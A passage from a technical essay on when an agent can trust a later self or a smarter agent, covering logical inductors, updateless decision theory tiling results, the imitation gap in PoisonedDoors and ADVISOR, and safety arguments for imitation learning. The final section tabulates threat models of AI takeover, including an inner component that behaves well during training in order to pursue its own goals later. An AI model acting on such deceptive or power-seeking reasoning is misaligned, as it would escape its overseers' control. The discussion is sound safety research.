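where φ is a sentence and ≳ means "at least, apart from an error that shrinks towards zero as the days go by". If we ask an inductor how likely φ is, supposing that it will later be more than 95 per cent sure of φ, the answer will be about 95 per cent or higher. This holds even if the inductor currently thinks φ is unlikely. The property has the same form as Simple Trust, with the inductor's later self as the expert.

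As with Reflection, exact figures cause trouble. Let φ be the sentence "my later probability for φ will be below 0.5". If the later probability is 0.5 or more, φ is false, so an inductor that supposes this should give φ a probability of about 0. A strict version of self-trust would demand at least 0.5. Garrabrant and colleagues avoid this by replacing the sharp threshold with one that takes effect gradually over a small range. The inductor gives φ a very low probability if it supposes that the later probability is exactly 0.5, but roughly 0.5 if it supposes that the later probability is extremely close to 0.5. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) describes this as giving the present self only "limited-precision access" to the later self's beliefs.

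### How this avoids the Löbian obstacle

The proof-based agent could not proceed because it needed the soundness schema for its own theory. The inductor does not have to prove any instance of that schema. Its self-trust is a relation between probabilities that allows for a small error at every stage, and Garrabrant and colleagues prove this relation from outside the inductor.

The sentence 0 = 1, which ruled out the schema for any consistent theory, shows the difference. The exact form of the self-trust property compares two amounts:

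- the probability that φ is true and the later self is more than p sure of it;
- p times the probability that the later self is more than p sure of it.

The first must be at least as large as the second, apart from the shrinking error. When φ is 0 = 1, the inductor learns that its later self won't believe the sentence, so both amounts are close to zero. The inductor therefore meets the requirement without giving 0 = 1 any credence.

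If PA is consistent, an inductor that reasons about PA comes to believe that no proof up to a given length leads to a contradiction, and that length can grow with time as fast as any computable function. The same holds for stronger theories, such as ZFC, if they are consistent. But the inductor's probability for the general statement "PA is consistent" never approaches 1, because PA neither proves nor disproves it. The inductor can rely on consistency up to any given length without needing the general statement, which Gödel's theorem prevents a consistent proof-based agent from proving about its own theory.

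### Accuracy in the limit

The self-trust property doesn't help A much on the day it has to decide. The test rules out only unlimited profits, so an inductor could set absurd prices for its first thousand days and still pass. Garrabrant and colleagues say that the errors may shrink very slowly, and that their algorithm is of theoretical interest but impractical. The guarantees also apply to endless sequences of similar questions, and don't establish that the inductor has learned the relevant pattern in time for any particular question.

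Garrabrant and colleagues point out that a logical inductor is also not a decision-making algorithm, even in the limited sense of deciding what to think about next. It has probabilities but no utilities, so self-trust can't show that the later self will use its better beliefs for the earlier self's purposes. In the fictitious example, a B with other goals might know whether G holds, but it would recommend the risky act either way.

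## An expected-utility agent that leaves a later choice open

In *Understanding Trust*, Demski and colleagues study agents that maximise expected utility and, unlike a logical inductor, have to decide whether to leave a choice to a later self. Here B is a later stage of A with the same goals. A may be able to fix B's choice in advance, for instance by rewriting its own code. The question is when A would rather leave B free to choose.

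On their definition, A trusts B if A doesn't prefer to modify B when given the opportunity. Trust therefore depends on which modifications are available. A might want to speed up B's memory but not to change B's goals. A property tiles when earlier stages of the agent trust later ones with respect to modifications that could remove it. Few properties will tile on their own, because the argument for keeping one usually relies on others. If A keeps a safety rule because it expects B to estimate risks carefully, later stages must also keep estimating risks carefully.

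The definition also applies to two separate agents. If A is a person and B is an AI, it concerns whether the person would have reason to wish that the AI decided differently. If A is an AI and B is a person, it concerns whether the AI would let the person act freely, even if that person intends to modify it or shut it down. Demski and colleagues call their results mathematical sketches, and think such theorems need much more development before people can draw much practical advice from them.

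### An agent that keeps its original probabilities

An agent can have good reason to bind its later self even when their goals match. In counterfactual mugging, an infallible predictor called Omega tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $10. On tails, it pays the agent $100, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. Before the toss, an agent that would pay has an expected gain of 0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $10 = $45, and one that would refuse has an expected gain of $0. Once the coin has landed on heads, paying only loses the agent $10. An agent that updates its probabilities on the coin will therefore refuse, and its earlier self, foreseeing this, would want to force it to pay.

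Updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, removes this conflict. The agent keeps judging actions by its prior, the probabilities it had at the outset, and takes the action it would have wanted to commit to. It pays on heads, so its earlier self has nothing to correct. The agent can still respond to what it sees, because it follows a policy, a table with an action for every possible observation, including any memories.

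Dai's first version, UDT 1.0, works out one entry of the table at a time. When an observation comes in, the agent picks the action with the highest expected utility for that observation, and may remain uncertain about the other entries. This can go wrong. Suppose someone asks the agent to press a red or a green button, erases its memory of the choice, tells it that this is the second round, and asks again. The agent knows it will get $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times and nothing for pressing one of each. If it thinks it has a 90 per cent chance of pressing red in the other round, it values red at 0.9 × 5 = $4.50 and green at 0.1 × 10 = $1. An agent that expects this in both rounds presses red twice and gets $5 when it could have had $10.

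Dai's later version, UDT 1.1, compares whole tables. There are four possible tables for the two rounds, and the one with green in both is worth the most, so the agent presses green twice.

### Setting every choice in advance

An easy tiling theorem for UDT 1.1 is that no self-modifying policy is strictly better than every policy without self-modification. Suppose a robot can open its case in the morning and rewire itself to do X in the evening. It could instead make the same movements in the morning without changing any wires, and simply do X in the evening. Demski and colleagues assume that expected utility depends only on outward behaviour, which is the same in both cases, so the two policies are equally good. Every self-modifying policy has an equivalent like this.

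They call this a fairness assumption. Some assumption like this is necessary, because a world that rewarded robots for rewiring themselves would give any robot a reason to do it. A fair world may punish an agent for walking east, since the agent could have walked another way, but not for running on code written in C++ instead of Python.

In the theorem, a single calculation settles what the robot does in both the morning and the evening, so A does not have to trust a choice it has not predicted. In the evening, B either reads its entry from the table or repeats the calculation and gets the same answer. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying in light of the Vingean principle, since A has already worked out B's choice. They add that it is not feasible to build a powerful agent by fixing all its responses in one big computation.

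UDT 1.0 is more promising, because A chooses while still uncertain about B's entry. But an agent facing the button problem has good reason to modify itself. In the first round, it could make itself press green in the second round, then press green now and collect $10. A tiling theorem for UDT 1.0 therefore has to exclude such coordination failures.

One way to rule out such cases is to assume that whenever some policy is at least as good as the agent's own, the agent also judges each single action in that policy to be at least as good as the one it would take. The agent that expects to press red violates this assumption, since it ranks pressing green in both rounds above pressing red in both, but ranks a single green press below a single red one. From this assumption and fairness, Demski and colleagues prove a tiling theorem for UDT 1.0 in a few lines. They are again dissatisfied, because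 the agent trusts itself only through "a bold and unjustifiable assumption that it believes its own decisions are good".

### A choice that A knows only by its rule

Their main result, Theorem 3, takes into account how B decides. Let A be the robot in the morning and B the same robot in the evening. Let *m* be the act of rewiring that forces B to do *b*, and let *m̂* be the same movements without the rewiring. E(u | A does *m*) is the utility A expects under its prior if it does *m*. The argmax of a set of options is the option with the highest value, and the max is that value.

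B follows UDT 1.0, so it takes the available action *b* that maximizes E(u | B does *b*). A knows this rule but has not done B's calculation, so it doesn't know whether B will choose X or Y. In this model, each observation has its own separate set of actions, so A can't copy B's action. It can only force the action or leave the choice to B.

The theorem is that no self-modifying act is strictly better than every ordinary one. For every *m*,

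E(u | A does *m*) ≤ max E(u | A does *a*),

where *a* ranges over the acts that modify nothing. The proof rests on five assumptions. Limited Self-Modification restricts what *m* can be: it forces exactly one action, at one observation other than the present one, and the forced action can't be another self-modification. This is why a single *b* is enough to describe what *m* does to B.

The other four assumptions each supply one step. The steps are easiest to follow in a simpler version that Demski and colleagues give in an appendix, where they compare rewiring only with the same movements without rewiring:

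1. Forcing *b* is worth exactly as much as going through the movements when B was going to do *b* anyway. So E(u | A does *m*) = E(u | A does *m̂* and B does *b*). This is Fine-Grained Fairness.
2. That is no more than the value of the best action B could take after *m̂*, by the meaning of "best".
3. A expects at least this much if B does "whichever action is best after *m̂*", even though A hasn't identified the action. This is Faith in Argmax.
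4. The action that is best after *m̂* is also the one B ranks highest without supposing anything about A's act. This is the coordination assumption.
5. A is already certain that B will do whatever B ranks highest, so supposing it changes nothing, and what remains is E(u | A does *m̂*). This is Knowledge of Decision Procedure.

So E(u | A does *m*) ≤ E(u | A does *m̂*), and the robot does at least as well by leaving its wires alone.

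The coordination assumption in this version requires B's best action to be the same whatever A does, which is very restrictive. In the button problem, the best button to press is the one pressed in the other round, so the assumption fails whatever the agent expects. Theorem 3 requires only that the action B ranks highest is B's part of the best pair of actions. The best pair here is green and green, and an agent ranks green highest if it thinks the chance of green in the other round is above one in three. The weaker assumption therefore holds for that agent and fails for the one that expects red.

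Theorem 3 adjusts Faith in Argmax to match. Suppose B does its part of the best pair, and A knows B's action only by that description. Faith in Joint Argmax requires

max E(u | A does *a* and B does its part of the best pair) ≥ max E(u | A does *a* and B does *b*),

where the left side takes the best *a* and the right side takes the best *a* and *b* together. The proof then compares *m* with the best ordinary act instead of *m̂*, and uses the assumptions in the same order.

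### Faith in argmax

A's trust in B comes mainly from Faith in Argmax. Suppose B, A's later self, can only do X or Y in the evening, and A values X at 10 and Y at 6. If A expects only 7 from "whatever my later self ranks highest", it will rewire itself to do X rather than leave B free, because X is worth 10.

A would arrive at 7 if it thought B had a 25% chance of doing X and a 75% chance of doing Y, since 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 6 = 7. This looks like a mistake, because B has the same prior and utilities as A and so should rank X first, which A could find out by comparing 10 with 6. A reasoner with unlimited time would make that comparison, recognize that "whatever B ranks highest" is X, and value it at 10, so Faith in Argmax would hold automatically. A reasoner with limited time may have separate estimates for X, Y and the description, and may have to act before making them consistent.

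Faith in Argmax doesn't require A's estimates to be right. Suppose X is really worth 2, but A's prior puts it at 10. A must then expect B's unnamed choice to be worth at least 10. B has the same prior, so it will make the same mistake, and A will let it. A trusts B in this sense if it sees no improvement to make, judging by its own estimates, even if B doesn't deserve that trust.

Demski and colleagues concede that the assumption is rather strong. A might know that an argmax attains the highest value on a list and still have little idea what that value is. Faith in Argmax also requires A's estimate for the unnamed choice to be at least as high as its estimate for the best named one, although A doesn't have to predict what B will choose. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is, and call it "almost a violation of the Vingean Principle".

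In a particular decision, a weaker assumption would often be enough for A. If A valued X at 5 and Y at 6, and still expected 7 from B's choice, it would leave the choice to B. Deep Blue's programmers were in roughly this position, since they couldn't put an exact value on the machine's next move but had no better move of their own to force. The theorem needs the stronger assumption because it covers every action A might consider forcing, including the one A rates highest.

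### Looking ahead with a reflective oracle

An agent that could foresee its own calculations would have no trouble with Faith in Argmax. Jessica Taylor, Christiano and Fallenstein developed reflective oracles in research at MIRI, partly so that an agent reasoning with probabilities could have beliefs about agents like itself. A program with such an oracle can even predict its own later output.

The robot could use the oracle in the morning to find out what B will do in the evening. If it learned that B will do X, it would value "whatever B ranks highest" at 10 and have no reason to rewire itself. But A would then be relying on a prediction of B's choice, much as the agent with the complete table does. Such a prediction makes trust easy, but no computer that anyone could feasibly build can make it. A theorem that assumes this ability therefore wouldn't explain how A can trust a choice it can't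 predict.

The argmax formula is also difficult because it places one expected value inside another. A has to estimate the utility of an action that it knows only as the one with the highest expected utility, so it must assign probabilities to facts about its own probabilities. Demski and colleagues suggest that Christiano's probabilistic logic, with its small gap in self-knowledge, could handle this without contradiction. That would improve the theorem, but the result would still be somewhat unrealistic because the logic is not computationally feasible.

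### A later self that has thought for longer

In Theorem 3, B uses the same probabilities as A and is more capable only because it has done a calculation that A hasn't. If B could also improve its probabilities by thinking, A would have a better reason to leave the choice open.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that X is worth 10 and that the value of Y depends on a long calculation. A has no time to do the calculation and thinks Y is equally likely to be worth 12 or 0, so it values Y at 6. B will finish the calculation, and will do Y if the answer is 12 and X if it is 0. A therefore expects 0.5 × 12 + 0.5 × 10 = 11 if it lets B choose, compared with 10 if it forces X.

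UDT has trouble with this case because it keeps judging actions by the prior. An updateless B would still value Y at 6, even after finding out that Y is worth 12. The LessWrong forum entry *Open-Minded Updatelessness*, which Demski edited in May 2026, explains that UDT works well in a well-defined problem to which the prior gives a high probability, but that in some senses it doesn't learn. This weakness is severe for a logical inductor, whose early beliefs can be almost anything.

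Demski and colleagues want an agent that acts on what it has worked out unless it has a good reason not to. They use a variant of counterfactual mugging as a model. Omega's coin is now biased, with every degree of bias equally likely, and the agent watches some practice tosses before the real one. The best policy depends on what Omega predicts:

- Omega may consider only what the agent would do after the tosses it actually saw. UDT 1.1 then pays if the probability of heads is below 10/11. After eight heads in a row this probability is 9/10, so the agent pays. After ten it is 11/12, so the agent refuses.
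- Omega may average over all the practice tosses the agent might have seen. The tosses then make no difference, and the agent pays even after ten heads.

UDT 1.1 therefore takes account of the evidence exactly when Omega does. Demski and colleagues want the same behaviour when the evidence comes from the agent's own thinking, but they don't yet know how to get it. One obstacle is that it isn't clear what counts as an observation. They propose treating the agent's complete list of beliefs as the observation. But a sentence stating all of a logical inductor's current probabilities is far longer than any sentence it has assigned a probability to so far.

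Sam Eisenstat proposed a modified logical inductor that extends its probabilities to these long sentences, so that each day's change of belief becomes an ordinary update on new evidence. Demski and colleagues conjecture that this inductor would, under some further conditions, let them adapt UDT 1.0 to an agent with limited time to think. They expect the resulting theorems to be "more realistic (if still woefully unrealistic)".

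Demski has loosened a different assumption. Theorem 3 treats self-modifying actions as a separate class and assumes they always work. According to *Understanding Trust project update* (Demski, 2026), the agent in a follow-up paper, *Communication & Trust*, believes that every action has some chance of disrupting its computation. For example, a robot that goes out in the rain may damage its circuits without meaning to modify anything. Demski considers the follow-up an incremental improvement.

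### Successors with other goals or another rule

Under Knowledge of Decision Procedure, A is certain that B will rank actions by A's own prior and utilities. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to a successor with different goals. In the example where X is worth 10 and Y is worth 6, a B with other goals might rank Y highest. If A thinks there is a 10 per cent chance of this, leaving B free is worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 6 = 9.6, and A does better by forcing X. Any nonzero chance would have the same effect, because B can at best do what A would have forced.

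A can accept some risk that B's goals differ from its own if B is likely to find something better than X. Suppose B will finish the calculation about Y, and would always do Y if its goals differed from A's. Leaving the choice open then has higher expected utility for A than forcing X, as long as the chance that B's goals differ is below 20 per cent.

The theorem also doesn't cover a successor with the same goals but a different decision rule. Suppose B updates on the result of Omega's coin flip and so refuses to pay on heads. A expects $45 from a successor that pays and nothing from B, so an updateless A would modify B if it could.

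The theorem also doesn't cover modifications that change many later choices at once. Demski and colleagues expect to relax Limited Self-Modification a good deal, but not completely. An agent that learns from experience can't learn how good a permanent change to itself is, because it won't have seen all the consequences at any finite time.

Even when all five assumptions hold, the theorem rules out only a strict preference for self-modification. If forcing X and leaving B free are both worth 10, A has no reason either to rewire itself or to refrain. A would have a reason to refrain if rewiring itself lowered utility, but Fine-Grained Fairness excludes that possibility.

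According to MATS's *Abram Demski*, a page for applicants to a research mentoring programme, Demski sees an agent's trust in itself as the simpler case to start with. Demski's eventual aim is to clarify when people can justifiably trust AI systems. One project offered to applicants uses two logical inductors that update on what they learn, one representing human progress in science and philosophy and the other representing the progress of AI. The problem is to find out when one inductor should trust the other.

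## Copying an agent whose knowledge or abilities one lacks

Suppose A knows that B reasons soundly and wants exactly what A wants. A can still do badly by copying B, because B's action may depend on knowledge or abilities that A lacks.

Machine learning researchers meet this problem in imitation learning, where a program (the student, A) learns a task by reproducing the choices of a teacher (B). The teacher often has information that the student will lack. When engineers train a robot to find its way around a house, for instance, the teacher may be a route-planning program with the complete floor plan, while the robot has only a camera.

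### A teacher that can see behind the doors

Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, showed how badly this can go with a task called PoisonedDoors. In each round the agent picks one door:

- Door 1 needs a code, which never changes. The right code earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0.
- The other doors open without a code. In each round, one of them at random hides a reward of 2, and each of the others hides a penalty of 2.

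B can see where the reward is, so it opens that door and earns 2 every time. A can't see behind the doors. Its best policy is to learn the code and open door 1, which earns 1 every time.

Suppose there are four doors and A learns by imitation. B opens doors 2, 3 and 4 equally often and never touches door 1, so A learns to pick one of those three at random. Its average payoff is 1/3 × 2 − 2/3 × 2 = −2/3. With N doors, the average is −2(N − 3)/(N − 1), which is about −1.56 for ten doors and approaches −2 as N grows. A would do better by typing random codes at door 1.

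A ends up choosing at random because every round looks the same to it. The usual training method penalises A by −log *p*, where *p* is the probability A gave to the door that B chose. If A gives each of the three doors a probability of one third, its average penalty is log 3, or about 1.10. If it favours one door with 0.8 and gives the others 0.1 each, the average rises to about 1.61. Weihs and colleagues prove the general rule that, for each observation o, a perfectly trained student follows

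π_A(o) = E[π_B(s) | A sees o],

where s is the full situation and π stands for an agent's probabilities of taking each action. In other words, the student averages the teacher's behaviour over all the situations that look the same to it. They call the difference between the student's behaviour and the teacher's the imitation gap.

A loses money because it only picks doors that B picks, and B never picks the one that suits an agent who can't see. Averaging isn't the cause, since A would also earn −2/3 on average if it opened door 2 in every round. By the training measure, always entering the code is the worst possible imitation, with an infinite penalty.

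A would do much better if B were present, because B's choice in that round would show A where the reward was. If A watched B open door 3, and the same reward were still there for A, it could open door 3 too and earn 2. The trained student has learned B's habits, but it has to choose without seeing what B would do this time.

In another example from the same paper, the agent stands in the middle of a line with a goal at one end. B sees the goal and walks straight to it. A can see only a short distance, so it should pick a direction, walk until the end comes into view, and turn back if the goal isn't there. But B goes left in half the rounds and right in the other half, so the imitator steps left or right at random until it can see an end. If each end is 10 steps away and A can see one step ahead, the sensible search takes 10 or 28 steps, or 19 on average. The imitator takes an average of 81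 steps to get within sight of an end and 91 to reach the goal.

Weihs and colleagues trained students on a two-dimensional version of this task. Students came close to the best possible performance when their teacher could see exactly as far as they could, but did far worse when the teacher could see even slightly further. The largest differences in vision didn't always give the worst results. Weihs and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why imitating "more intelligent" teachers can produce worse students.

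### Letting the student disobey

Their remedy, presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2021, was a training method called ADVISOR (Adaptive Insubordination). During training, an extra component tries to predict B's choice from what A can see, as a test of whether A has enough information to imitate B. A learns mainly by imitation where the prediction is good, and mainly by reinforcement learning, which means trying actions and repeating those that earn rewards, where it is poor.

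The weight on imitation is e^(−αd), where d measures how far the prediction is from B's actual choice and α controls how fast the weight falls. At the start of a round with four doors, the component can only assign a probability of one third to each of B's doors, so d is log 3 and the weight is 3^(−α). With α = 4, the lowest value in the experiments, the weight is 1/81, so A can almost ignore B's choice of door. A can presumably still learn the code by imitating B, though, because the code never changes. Otherwise, A would have to find it by chance among 59,049 possibilities, since it had ten digits with three possible values each.

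The results below are average rewards. For each method, Weihs and colleagues estimated how well the best of ten randomly chosen training settings would do.

| Training method | PoisonedDoors | Dark maze with lava |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning only | 0 | 0 |
| Imitation only | −0.59 | 0 |
| Imitation and reinforcement learning combined | −0.17 | 0 |
| Learning from recorded demonstrations | −0.09 | 0 |
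| ADVISOR | 1 | 0.80 |

The score for pure imitation is slightly higher than the theoretical −0.67, as one would expect from a best-of-ten figure. In the maze, the agent can gather information by turning on a light before crossing. B already knows the whole maze and crosses it in the dark, so an agent that imitates B never learns to use the light.

Weihs and colleagues designed these tasks to expose the gap, which partly explains the large differences. On a standard test in which a simulated robot navigates to a given point in a house, ADVISOR succeeded 88.2 per cent of the time, compared with 79.0 for reinforcement learning and 76.7 for imitation. When the robot had to find a named object, reinforcement learning alone did slightly better than ADVISOR, with 31.6 per cent against 29.9, and imitation succeeded 13.6 per cent of the time. ADVISOR also needs many attempts and a reward after each,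 so it doesn't help an agent that faces an important decision only once.

### Changing the teacher

*Guided Policy Optimization under Partial Observability* (2025) uses the word "inimitable" for a teacher whose decisions depend on information the student lacks. According to *RAIL* (2026), the gap disappears if, once we know what the student sees, learning what the teacher sees tells us nothing more about the teacher's action. PoisonedDoors doesn't meet this condition, because what B sees determines which door it opens. *RAIL* also describes how small errors can grow over a long task, because each one can take the student further from the situations it trained on.

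Another approach is to restrict the teacher. *Teacher-Student Representational Alignment for Reinforcement Learning-Driven Imitation Learning* (2026) describes a method that hides the teacher's private information while the teacher learns the task. The teacher then has to find a strategy the student can imitate, one that works with the information both agents share. In PoisonedDoors, such a teacher would learn to enter the code. In a related experiment on robots that search for objects, *Racing the Clock* (2026) compares a teacher that knows where the object is with one that has to search room by room.

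These methods remove one of B's advantages by making it less well informed. B can still be worth copying if it makes better use of the shared information than A would. But the methods require control over how B learns, which A doesn't have if it merely comes across B.

A similar gap appears when a language model learns from a copy of itself that has seen the solution to a problem. *Beyond Absolute Imitation* (2026) measured, on 1,000 mathematics examples, how much probability the informed teacher gives to continuations that the student would rate as unlikely. One explanation it offers is that teacher and student often agree in the early steps, but small deviations accumulate as the student's answer gets longer. On long problems, a teacher that had seen the full solution was often a less reliable guide than one that had seen only part of it.

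### The first step of a plan that only B can finish

A can have all of B's information and still lack B's abilities. Suppose, with invented numbers, that A and B both want to reach a mountain hut. Taking the footpath is worth 6 to either. Climbing a steep gully is quicker, so reaching the hut that way is worth 10, but getting stuck in it is worth −10.

B succeeds in the gully 95 per cent of the time, so the gully is worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 10 = 9 to B. A succeeds only 20 per cent of the time, so to A it is worth 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 10 = −6. B is right to choose the gully, but A would make a serious mistake by following. The first few metres may be easy, so A could copy B's first step perfectly and discover the problem only later.

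As with the grandmaster's sacrifice, the first step is good only for an agent that can manage the rest.

Copying is less risky if A can undo it. Suppose A could turn back if the gully got too hard and then take the path, for a total value of 5. Trying the gully would then be worth 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 5 = 6, the same as taking the path from the start.

Arbital's *Against mimicry*, an essay from Paul Christiano's blog on AI control, shows that even a careful imitator can go wrong like this. Christiano considers a "copycat" AI that predicts what its user would do and does the same. This design is attractive because the AI should never do anything the user wouldn't do, such as planning to take over the world.

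Suppose a person is teaching a robot to stack blocks. The person succeeds in 95 per cent of trials, taking about 3 seconds, and in the rest the pile collapses after the second block. The robot can stack the blocks too, but it needs 10 seconds. It can also reproduce the person's collapses almost exactly. By many natural measures, the robot's best imitation is to fail every time. A collapse matches what the person does in 5 per cent of trials, whereas anyone who saw a 10-second stack would know at once that it was the robot's.

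We want the robot to stack the blocks slowly, which the person never does. Entering the code at door 1 and taking the footpath are similar cases, where the best action for A is one that B has no reason to take.

Christiano is less worried about an imitator that lacks some of the person's information, since it can predict the person's behaviour from its own sensor data. PoisonedDoors suggests that missing information is a more serious problem than his essay implies, because an imitator that predicts B's choice from what A can see earns −2/3.

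Christiano's fallback is to have the AI maximise either what it infers the person is trying to achieve or the score a human rater would give its actions as versions of the intended behaviour. Either would favour the slow stack. But Christiano wants to avoid some of the problems of maximisation, so he thinks direct imitation is worth trying to repair.

### B's example and B's advice

Philosophers distinguish what a person would do if fully rational from what that person should do as they actually are. In 1975 Gary Watson described a squash player who, during a humiliating defeat, wants to hit his opponent in the face with his racket. Michael Smith used the case in his 1995 paper "Internal Reasons". If the player were fully rational, he would be calm and would walk over and shake his opponent's hand. But the actual player is so angry that if he gets close enough to shake hands, he will hit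 his opponent, so he should leave the court instead.

The rational self would set an example by shaking hands, but it would advise the angry player to leave. Smith argues that what a person has reason to do depends on the ideal agent's advice, which takes into account the person's actual situation, including any weaknesses the ideal agent doesn't share.

A can therefore ask B, "What should I do?" instead of "What would you do?" On the mountain, B would climb the gully itself but tell A to take the path. The person with the blocks would tell the robot to go slowly. In PoisonedDoors, B could name the right door if A could ask in every round. If A could ask only once, B should tell it the code for door 1.

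B may be in a good position to give this advice. Under the Vingean principle, A can't work out everything B will do, but B can still work out how A will carry on after the first step and take that into account.

A still has to trust B, though. If B says "take the path" and gives no reason A can check, A follows the advice only because it comes from B. A now also depends on B's knowledge of A. In the example, the gully is better for A only if A's chance of success there is above 80 per cent. If B means well but thinks the chance is 85 per cent when it is 20, B will still recommend the gully.

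Asking for advice also doesn't reduce the risk that B has other goals, and may make those goals harder to detect. B risks its own safety when it climbs the gully, but not when it only tells A to climb. The suggester in Fallenstein and Soares's model avoids the need for trust by attaching a proof to its advice. That proof is about the expected utility of A itself taking the action, so it would also have to account for A's limits.

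### Learning from B without copying it

A can also use B's behaviour as evidence about the world and then make its own choice. *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning through Implicit Imitation* (Price and Boutilier, 2003) describes a method for this. The learner knows how much reward it gets in each state, but doesn't know which state each action will lead to. It watches a more experienced agent, the mentor, move from one state to another. The learner doesn't need to see which actions the mentor takes, and the mentor doesn't need to cooperate or have the same goals.

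A reinforcement learner normally estimates the value V of a state s from the immediate reward R(s) and the best state it expects to reach next. Price and Boutilier add one more option, "whatever B does here":

V(s) = R(s) + γ · max{ Σ Pr(s, a, t)·V(t) for A's best action a, Σ Pr_B(s, t)·V(t) }.

Both sums run over the possible next states t. Pr(s, a, t) is A's estimate of the chance that action a leads from s to t, and Pr_B(s, t) is the fraction of B's moves from s that have gone to t. The factor γ is slightly below 1 and discounts later rewards. The rewards and values are all A's own.

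Suppose that γ is 0.9, R(s) is 0, and the best of A's known actions leads to a state worth 4. A has seen B leave s ten times, reaching a state worth 10 eight times and a state worth 0 twice. B's move is therefore worth 8 on average, and V(s) rises from 3.6 to 7.2. A now has a reason to go to s and find out how B did it. If A had valued the first of those states at −5 instead of 10, B's move would have been worth −4 to A, and A would have ignored it and kept its estimate of 3.6.

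A small number of observations of B may be misleading, so the method includes a confidence test. A subtracts a penalty for uncertainty from each of the two estimates and uses whichever is then higher. If A has seen B leave s only once, the penalty may lower the estimate based on B from 7.2 to 2, while A's own well-tested estimate drops only from 3.6 to 3, so A relies on its own experience.

When B's move looks best, A still has to work out which action produces it. A picks the action whose results, as far as it knows, look most like B's. This choice may be wrong at first, so A must keep experimenting.

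The basic method assumes that A can do whatever B does. If A can't climb the gully, watching B climb it would make A overestimate the value of standing at the bottom. Price and Boutilier therefore add a feasibility test, in which A looks for evidence that it can produce the same result. If it can't, A can look for a short detour back to B's route. They report that the test and the detour search were both crucial when the agents' abilities differed, and that the method sped up learning on navigation problems they had chosen to illustrate it.

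Implicit imitation handles differences in goals and abilities better than it handles hidden information. It assumes that A can observe the full state of the world, so it doesn't apply to PoisonedDoors as it stands. A also has to test its abilities by trial and error, which is a poor way to learn about a gully where one failure could be fatal.

### Is imitation at least safe?

A poor imitator might still be a harmless one. Cohen and Hutter, in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, argue that an advanced AI trained to imitate humans would probably not cause human extinction. They have in mind the kind of system that Arbital's *Imitation-based agent* describes, which matches as closely as possible what a particular human would do. Their basic argument is short:

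1. No human has ever gained total control over humanity.
2. If someone did, they would very probably not accept human extinction.
3. An advanced imitator will probably imitate humans well.
4. An AI that took control and let humanity die out would be a terrible imitation of a human. So an advanced imitator is very unlikely to do this.

Cohen and Hutter conclude that anyone who thinks otherwise needs a rigorous argument, and they reply to six arguments that others have made. Most of these arguments describe some part of the program taking over the imitator's output for its own purposes. The last column below covers whether each reply would still work if the imitator copied B, an agent smarter than itself, a case they don't discuss.

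| Argument that imitators are dangerous | Reply | Does the reply work for B? |
|---|---|---|
| The part that decides what to think about seizes control of the world to improve its predictions. | It has only ever affected its own computation, so it has no reason to think it can affect the world. | Yes |
| The imitator suspects that intelligent beings are broadcasting its data, and copies the harmful "mistakes" they insert. | A simpler theory explains the data without these beings. | Yes |
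| "Achieve X optimally" is simpler than "achieve X as a human would", so the imitator learns to act optimally. | Humans clearly don't act optimally, and an advanced imitator would notice. | Not if B is close to optimal |
| An imitator of human text comes to believe it is continuing a story about an AI that takes over the world. | A human author couldn't write a plan that would really work. | Not if B could |
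| An imitator that can simulate human planning contains a planner, which plans a takeover. | Human planning is limited, and nothing carries out the simulated plan. | Only the second half |
| A part with its own goals imitates well during training so that it can act on those goals later. | It has no reason to believe in a world beyond training, and training would wear it away. | Mostly |

The replies that carry over concern the imitator's internal workings, which don't depend much on whom it imitates. Cohen and Hutter are less certain about the final reply, because part of it depends on how engineers build the network. The replies that fail rely on human limitations.

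The basic argument is also much weaker here. We know from history that no human has ever taken control of humanity, but we have no such record for a newly built B. If B would take control, a perfect imitation of B would do so too. The claim about extinction concerns goals, so it holds for B only if B's goals are good, as we assume here.

The claim that the imitator will imitate well is also harder to defend here, because an advanced AI may be able to do almost everything a human can, while A by definition lacks some of B's abilities. A's imitation may then differ from B's behavior in ways that matter, as with the robot that always drops the blocks. A could begin one of B's ambitious plans and be unable to finish it safely, even though B would have done no harm.

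To remedy poor imitation, ADVISOR has the student learn from rewards wherever it can't imitate, and Christiano falls back on maximisation. Cohen and Hutter think imitators pose little risk, but they consider highly competent agents that plan over the long term, including reinforcement learners, a serious threat. If A makes up for what it lacks by pursuing rewards over the long term, we can no longer argue that it is safe because it only imitates.
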